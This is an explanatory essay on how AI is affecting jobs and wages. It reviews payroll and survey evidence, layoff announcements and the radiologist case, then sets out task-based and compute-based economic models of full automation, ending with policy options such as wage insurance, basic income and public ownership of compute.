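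Workers who use chatbots earn more than those who don't, but they already did before ChatGPT was released, so Humlum and Vestergaard compared how each group's earnings changed afterward. The changes were almost the same. Two years after the release, their estimates rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2% in either direction, even for people who used chatbots every day. Some users moved to better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to affect the average.

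Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at those that don't. This held even where employers also paid for chatbots and trained staff to use them. If AI were causing the decline, employment should have fallen faster at the workplaces that use AI most.

This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline, but it has limits. The records end in December 2024, two months before Anthropic first released Claude Code, so they cover chatbots and not today's agents. About 41% of workers use chatbots even where their employer does nothing to support it, according to RFBerlin's research summary *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, so the comparison is between heavier and lighter use. The comparison would also miss any harm beyond the firms using AI, for example if those firms took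 customers from competitors who then stopped hiring.

In the Danish research, 85% of users said they spent the time AI saved them on other tasks in their job. About 17% of users at workplaces that promote chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI's output for mistakes. If AI saves twenty people half an hour each, their employer can't easily cut one job, because the remaining work is still spread among all twenty.

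Evidence from other countries is similar. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that most firms use AI but few have noticed much effect on employment. In a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) found that AI had raised productivity at European firms by about 4% without reducing employment.

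AI could hurt pay even if it doesn't reduce employment. Edlich and Slok (2026) studied 321 American occupations in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a white paper from the investment firm Apollo. They estimated a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations where people use Claude most, with no detectable effect on employment. They think companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. The payroll data only slightly support this. Base pay has grown a little more slowly in exposed jobs for people who stayed with the same firm, but not for new hires. The white paper's largest effect, 24.3%, is for service workers, whom chatbots are unlikely to affect most.

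### Programmers

Programmers use AI more than almost anyone, so they ought to be among the first to lose work to it, and there are signs that beginners already have. The first version of the payroll study, in August 2025, found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Technology companies have also announced 178,450 job cuts so far in 2026, 16% more than by the same point last year, even though cuts across the economy fell sharply. The technology companies' cuts include salespeople, recruiters and managers as well as programmers.

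The case against AI as the main cause is also stronger for programmers than for other occupations. Technology companies over-hired the most during the pandemic. In 2022, a change in US tax law stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software, which made programmers more expensive just before ChatGPT appeared. Danish software developers who used chatbots did no worse than those who didn't.

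It is fairly clear that fewer people now start programming careers at large American firms. There is no good evidence so far that many experienced programmers have lost jobs to AI. This could already be out of date, because AI agents improved so much during 2026 and the detailed data stop in June.

### Employment as a whole

The latest official American jobs figures are weak, but they don't appear to show mass unemployment. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected it to gain over 90,000. Unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Hourly pay rose by 3.0% over the year, below inflation of nearly 4%.

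The low unemployment rate doesn't rule out a weak job market. The American workforce is ageing and immigration has fallen, so unemployment can stay low even when employers add very few jobs. The rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and it counts a law graduate working in a café as employed.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied the group that people worry about most. Using official survey data for June to August 2026, when many new graduates look for work, they found no jump in unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who want a job but aren't looking for one added almost two percentage points to the rate, but this wider measure didn't rise significantly either. These findings can be consistent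 with the payroll study's, because graduates who take a different kind of job from the one they trained for are not counted as unemployed.

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the share of all workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the shares of the most vulnerable occupations should shrink. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the lab's first study, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a largely stable labour market. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

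This approach can miss shifts between age groups. If a bank replaces some of its 23-year-old analysts with the same number of 40-year-olds, neither the number of analysts nor the mix of occupations changes. Young workers make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. A gap of 21 percentage points in that group's growth therefore equals at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21), so a serious problem for people in their early twenties would barely show up in national totals.

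A more alarming figure appeared in November. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research groups. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. The actual number, about 31.9 million, has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs.

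The fall of 700,000 was measured, but the other 800,000 are jobs that would exist only if growth had continued as before. Higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring could explain some of the shortfall, as the report's researchers acknowledge. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT came out, when few companies can have reorganised much work around it. The report's figures on job adverts are more specific to AI. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of adverts for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed.

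### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. They attributed 20,992 of those cuts, or 28%, to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about a fifth of all cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

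Official unemployment figures imply that about 166 million Americans have jobs, so the cuts blamed on AI in 2026 affect fewer than one job in a thousand. Total cuts fell by 41% from the year before, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). More than half of that drop came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025. AI's share of the total therefore rose partly because there were fewer cuts for other reasons.

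The companies' explanations are also hard to check. An executive who cuts staff because sales are poor may prefer to tell investors that AI is making the company more efficient. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of upsetting the remaining staff. Some of the announced cuts are to jobs that AI can't do yet. Procter & Gamble, for example, announced in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, with the help of automation. A single announcement of that kind can make up most of a month's total, which helps explain how the total could rise 16-fold in a month when AI had changed very little.

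However, more kinds of companies now cite AI as a reason for layoffs. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, as saying that consumer-goods makers and insurers now do so, "not just technology companies". Insurance has lost jobs for 13 months in a row, according to official figures, so the announcements in that industry, at least, fit a real decline. But layoff announcements don't capture reduced hiring, the effect that researchers have the best evidence of, such as when a company decides not to replace a junior analyst who leaves.

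## What would happen to jobs if AI could do most work?

AI has hardly changed total employment so far, but it can't yet do most jobs from start to finish. If it learns to do most tasks and people keep the rest, employment could fall or rise, depending largely on how much more customers buy when prices drop. If AI can do every task, there would probably still be paid work, but the pay might not cover the rent.

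### Why losing tasks doesn't have to mean losing the job

Making and selling a shirt involves design, spinning, weaving, accounting and marketing, and a machine that takes over the weaving leaves the rest to people. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses this idea to explain how technology changes the demand for workers. Automation displaces people from some tasks, but it also raises productivity, which increases demand for people in the remaining tasks. Other technologies create new tasks that people do better than machines, such as database design and computer security.

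Automation can lower workers' total pay by displacing them and raise it by increasing productivity. Total pay equals the value of output times labour's share of it, and in the simplest version of the model that share is the share of tasks people do. If automation cuts it from 60% to 50%, output has to grow by 20% to keep total pay the same. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces won't raise output that much, so for each task it takes over, it can be worse for workers than a much cheaper machine.

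Industrial robots seem to have hurt workers on balance. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises a 2020 study by the same two economists, which found that one extra robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

New tasks have made up for a great deal of automation in the past. About half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. Most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, according to another study described in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* But nothing guarantees that new tasks will keep up with automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the three decades before 2019, displacement was stronger than before and new tasks added considerably less.

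*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) argues that task-based job forecasts usually assume automation takes over tasks one at a time, leaving a person to coordinate the rest. An agent that handles a whole workflow could take over the coordination too. This is a weakness in the forecasts, although agents still need people to step in on many longer tasks, even at OpenAI.

### If output per worker doubles

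Take an industry where AI doubles what each worker produces and competition halves the price. Economists measure how strongly customers respond by the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^e. Each unit now takes half as much labour, so employment changes by a factor of

2^e ÷ 2 = 2^(e − 1)

| Elasticity (e) | Sales afterwards | Employment afterwards |
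|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 141% | 71% |
| 1 | 200% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283% | 141% |

The same technology can therefore cut an industry's jobs by almost a third or increase them by two-fifths. People don't eat twice as much bread when it costs half as much, which helps explain why tractors and harvesters pushed so many people out of farming. Demand for software probably responds more to price, though downloads haven't kept pace with AI's effect on coding so far.

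The calculation depends on prices falling. If companies keep the savings as profit, sales stay the same and half the jobs disappear, whatever the value of e.

The price elasticity of demand, e, also can't stay high enough to increase employment forever. If output per worker rose 100-fold and e were still 1.5, employment would rise tenfold, but customers would have to buy 1,000 times as much. At some point they would have enough, and e would drop. With an e of 0.5, the same 100-fold rise would leave a tenth of the jobs.

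### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though Inside Story also quotes him as saying "It might be ten years", and ten years have now passed.

*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since then. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In 2026, training programmes offered 1,241 places in diagnostic radiology, 31 more than the year before, and filled 97.6% of them, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026).

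Hinton was partly right about the technology. A 2017 model could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and American regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains why this hasn't made radiologists unnecessary. Most models look for one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital they weren't trained on. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching.

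Demand has grown too. The number of scans at 167 American practices rose by 31% between early 2018 and early 2024, according to Marit Health, a company that publishes data on doctors' pay. The earlier switch from film to digital images raised radiologists' productivity at one Vancouver hospital by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Americans' use of imaging grew by 60% from 2000 to 2008, and Mousa reports no layoffs. This is consistent with elastic demand but doesn't prove it, because 60% is more than the productivity gain for X-rays but less than the gain for CT scans.

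The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience when Hinton spoke in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depended on many things outside it. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis. Gans's distinction seems right, but he goes too far in concluding that the survival of radiologists should make us more confident that AI won't displace people in general.

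Radiologists have unusual protection from automation, and programmers have nothing comparable. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, and many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. One reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images, so the 36% figure may be out of date.

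Wendie Berg, a breast imaging specialist, expects that AI working without a doctor could still bring "dramatic shifts in compensation" because many of her colleagues' pay depends on how many scans they read, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026). Someone who began training in 2016 could be working into the 2050s, so AI may yet affect their career. But Hinton gave a deadline of ten years at most, and a student who took his advice would have missed a very well-paid start to a career.

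### If AI can do the new tasks as well

New tasks have helped workers because people could do them and machines couldn't. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) point out that many of these tasks are new combinations of old ones. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for example, combines deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it. An AI that can do all of those steps could also do a new job that combines them as soon as someone invents it.

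Economists often reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used to explain why countries trade. As Benzell and Fradkin discuss in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, even a superhuman AI has opportunity costs, because computers busy with one task can't do another. An invented example shows how this works:

| | Reports per hour | Designs per hour | Reports given up for each design |
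|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 4 | 0.1 | 40 |

The AI is better at both making designs and writing reports, but it can make more designs if a person writes the reports. So there is always something useful for that person to do.

Comparative advantage guarantees her a job, but the cost of the compute that could replace her limits her wage. The four reports she finishes in an hour would take the AI 2.4 minutes. If the AI costs $2 an hour to run, nobody has a reason to pay her more than 8 cents an hour.

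Eight cents an hour would buy a worker more than it does today, because reports would cost 2 cents each and designs 20 cents. An hour's pay would buy four reports, as many as she can write in that time, or 0.4 of a design, four times what she could make herself. But AI doesn't create more land in central London, and she couldn't rent a room there on 8 cents an hour.

### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, applies this reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work given enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. The economy can keep growing without an increase in supplementary work.

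Comparative advantage can't reserve bottleneck work for people. If only people produced energy, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the shortage would hold the whole economy back. It would pay to use compute there as well. Once AI does some of all the bottleneck work, a worker is worth the compute she saves:

wage = A × c

Here c is the compute needed to replace the worker, and A is the output that one extra unit of compute produces. People in supplementary work earn even less than this limit, because employers would otherwise automate their jobs too.

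Output keeps growing with compute while wages stop, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. In the model, that share can't exceed

human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute)

where human compute is what it would take to replace everyone's work. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would then equal 80,000 to 8 million times today's machines. If compute doubled every year, the machines would catch up in about 16 to 23 years. The fall in labour's share could therefore take a long time, unless AI needs much less compute than a brain to do the same work, as it already does for arithmetic.

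Total wages in this model never fall below their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in an efficient economy they must earn at least that much as a group. Particular workers can still lose badly. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land, because workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

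### Korinek and Suh's model

Wages can collapse in an economic model by Korinek and Suh. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that automation advances from the easiest to the hardest. Wages depend on how fast automation advances compared with how fast the economy builds machines, computers and other capital.

A simplified version shows why. Say that production needs every task in equal amounts, and that a unit of capital does as much as a worker in any task it can do. The table gives the wage as a multiple of what a worker produces with no capital:

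| Share of tasks automated | 4 units of capital per worker | 9 units of capital per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 4 | 4 |
| 85% | 1 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

At first, automation helps workers, because machines do the automated tasks and people concentrate on the few left. With 4 units of capital per worker and 85% of tasks automated, there aren't enough machines for all the automated tasks, so people have to do some of them too, and everyone's wage drops to what a machine could produce in their place. More capital postpones the drop. In the full model, tasks can partly replace each other, so wages decline more gradually.

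Wages can collapse before AI can do everything and then recover once investment catches up with automation, as they do in one of Korinek and Suh's simulations. Wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain too hard for machines, but if AI eventually does every task, they collapse however much people save and invest.

The apparent contradiction with Restrepo comes mostly from the two models' different starting points. His guarantee compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages are high before full automation because capital already does many of the tasks, and then fall back to what a worker could produce without any capital. The comparison with wages just before full automation is more relevant to people alive today, few of whom could match their present income without machines.

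Others question the assumption that AI can do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that people would keep an important role if some essential physical work were impossible or very expensive to automate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the limit is the cost of having people verify what AI produces, since unchecked AI work can look valuable without being so. That fits today's AI companies, where human code review is already a bottleneck. But people would keep the work of verification only as long as they did it better than AI or society insisted that they do it.

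### Forecasts of job losses

In the most widely quoted forecast, Dario Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. The forecast covers only those jobs, so it could come true even if far fewer than half of all workers lost theirs. Amodei has since argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

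Hinton expects the owners of AI to use it to replace workers, causing "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits" (quoted in O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*). He blames the economic system rather than AI. His prediction has no number or date, so it is more a warning than a forecast.

Daron Acemoglu, however, estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 5% of tasks over a decade, or half a percent a year. At that pace, the creation of new tasks for people could plausibly keep up with automation. O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of the gap between low and high estimates of AI's economic effect to whether the estimates assume AGI.

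The best survey of expert opinion is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger and colleagues, 2026), which questioned academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The typical respondent in every group expected substantial AI progress by 2030 but only a small decline in labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), and expected most of that decline to come from an ageing population.

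The survey also included a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI matches a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. According to HCAMag, a trade magazine, the economists' median forecasts for American labor force participation in 2050 were 55.0% with rapid progress and 59.2% with slow progress, compared with 62.6% in 2025. The 4.2-point difference between the two forecasts is about 12 million people at today's population.

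That is a remarkably small effect for machines that could do nearly everything. One possible explanation is that people would keep working for lower pay, as in Restrepo's model. Participation also counts unemployed people who are looking for work, so it could stay high even if many people couldn't find jobs. Or the economists may not have fully imagined the scenario, much as AI researchers gave very different dates for automating "tasks" and "occupations". The economists were also uncertain, and their range for rapid progress went down to 45.5%. They answered before AI's mathematical results of autumn 2026 and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

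### What a short timetable would add

The same loss of jobs does more damage if it happens quickly. In the demand example with an e of 0.5, employment falls to 71% of its old level. Spread over ten years, that is a fall of 3.4% a year. If people work for about 40 years, about 2.5% of them retire each year, so employers could manage most of the reduction by hiring fewer beginners. Over two years, the fall is 16% a year, and employers would have to dismiss many experienced people at once.

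People who lost their jobs to AI would also have fewer other jobs to move into. The occupations that replaced the jobs of 1940 took decades to appear. Radiologists spend five or six years in specialist training, and even a two-year course is risky if AI may be able to do the new job before the student finishes.

Korinek and Suh based two of their scenarios on the range Hinton gave in May 2023, with full automation after 5 or 20 years. Wages collapse in both, but in the 20-year scenario a 45-year-old could reach retirement first. They also find that deliberately slowing automation could benefit workers significantly, though society would give up a growing share of output.

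How suddenly work changes depends on how much compute is available, as well as on when AI can do the work. Restrepo describes two kinds of transition. If compute is scarce, employers automate the tasks that are cheapest to automate first, and workers move gradually to others. If compute is plentiful and automation is limited by algorithms, employers automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Wages then jump, and workers whose tasks AI can't do yet earn a large premium until it can. An early, sudden software breakthrough could therefore still spread slowly if there weren't enough chips to run it on.

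### What governments could do

Wage insurance pays workers who lose a job and take a lower-paid one part of the difference in pay for a limited time. If it covered half, someone who went from $80,000 to $50,000 would get $15,000 a year. It is well suited to a transition in which some workers suddenly lose income and others don't. Its main weakness is that workers must find another job to benefit. If AI pushed down wages almost everywhere, too many people would also claim and too few would pay in.

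If income moves from workers to the owners of machines, taxes have to shift too, because governments rely heavily on taxing pay and could lose revenue just as more people need help. O'Neill and colleagues favour a wealth tax, and other proposals would tax capital income or compute. The usual objection is that such taxes discourage investment. This could hurt workers too, since in Korinek and Suh's model more capital keeps wages up until automation is complete. A tax on compute is also hard to collect from data centres abroad, and it would fall on a hospital using AI to find tumours as much as on a company using it to replace clerks.

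A universal basic income would give everyone a regular payment whether or not they worked, so unlike wage insurance it would still help if there were hardly any jobs. But paying each of roughly 275 million American adults $12,000 a year would cost $3.3 trillion, more than half of what the federal government now collects. An economy growing as fast as in the AGI scenarios could easily afford that, but today's would need very large tax rises, and nobody knows when the faster growth would arrive. The payment also wouldn't replace the sense of being needed that many people get from work, which Restrepo's title refers to.

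Governments could instead own part of the AI economy. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. Citizens would have an income that grew with AI, and the government wouldn't have to raise a tax every time profits rose. However, the government would have to buy its stakes at prices that already reflect investors' high expectations, or take them from their owners. It would also profit from the companies it is supposed to regulate, which could make it reluctant to slow them down for safety reasons. Most countries have no leading AI company to own, so their workers could lose income to firms whose profits their governments can't tax or share.
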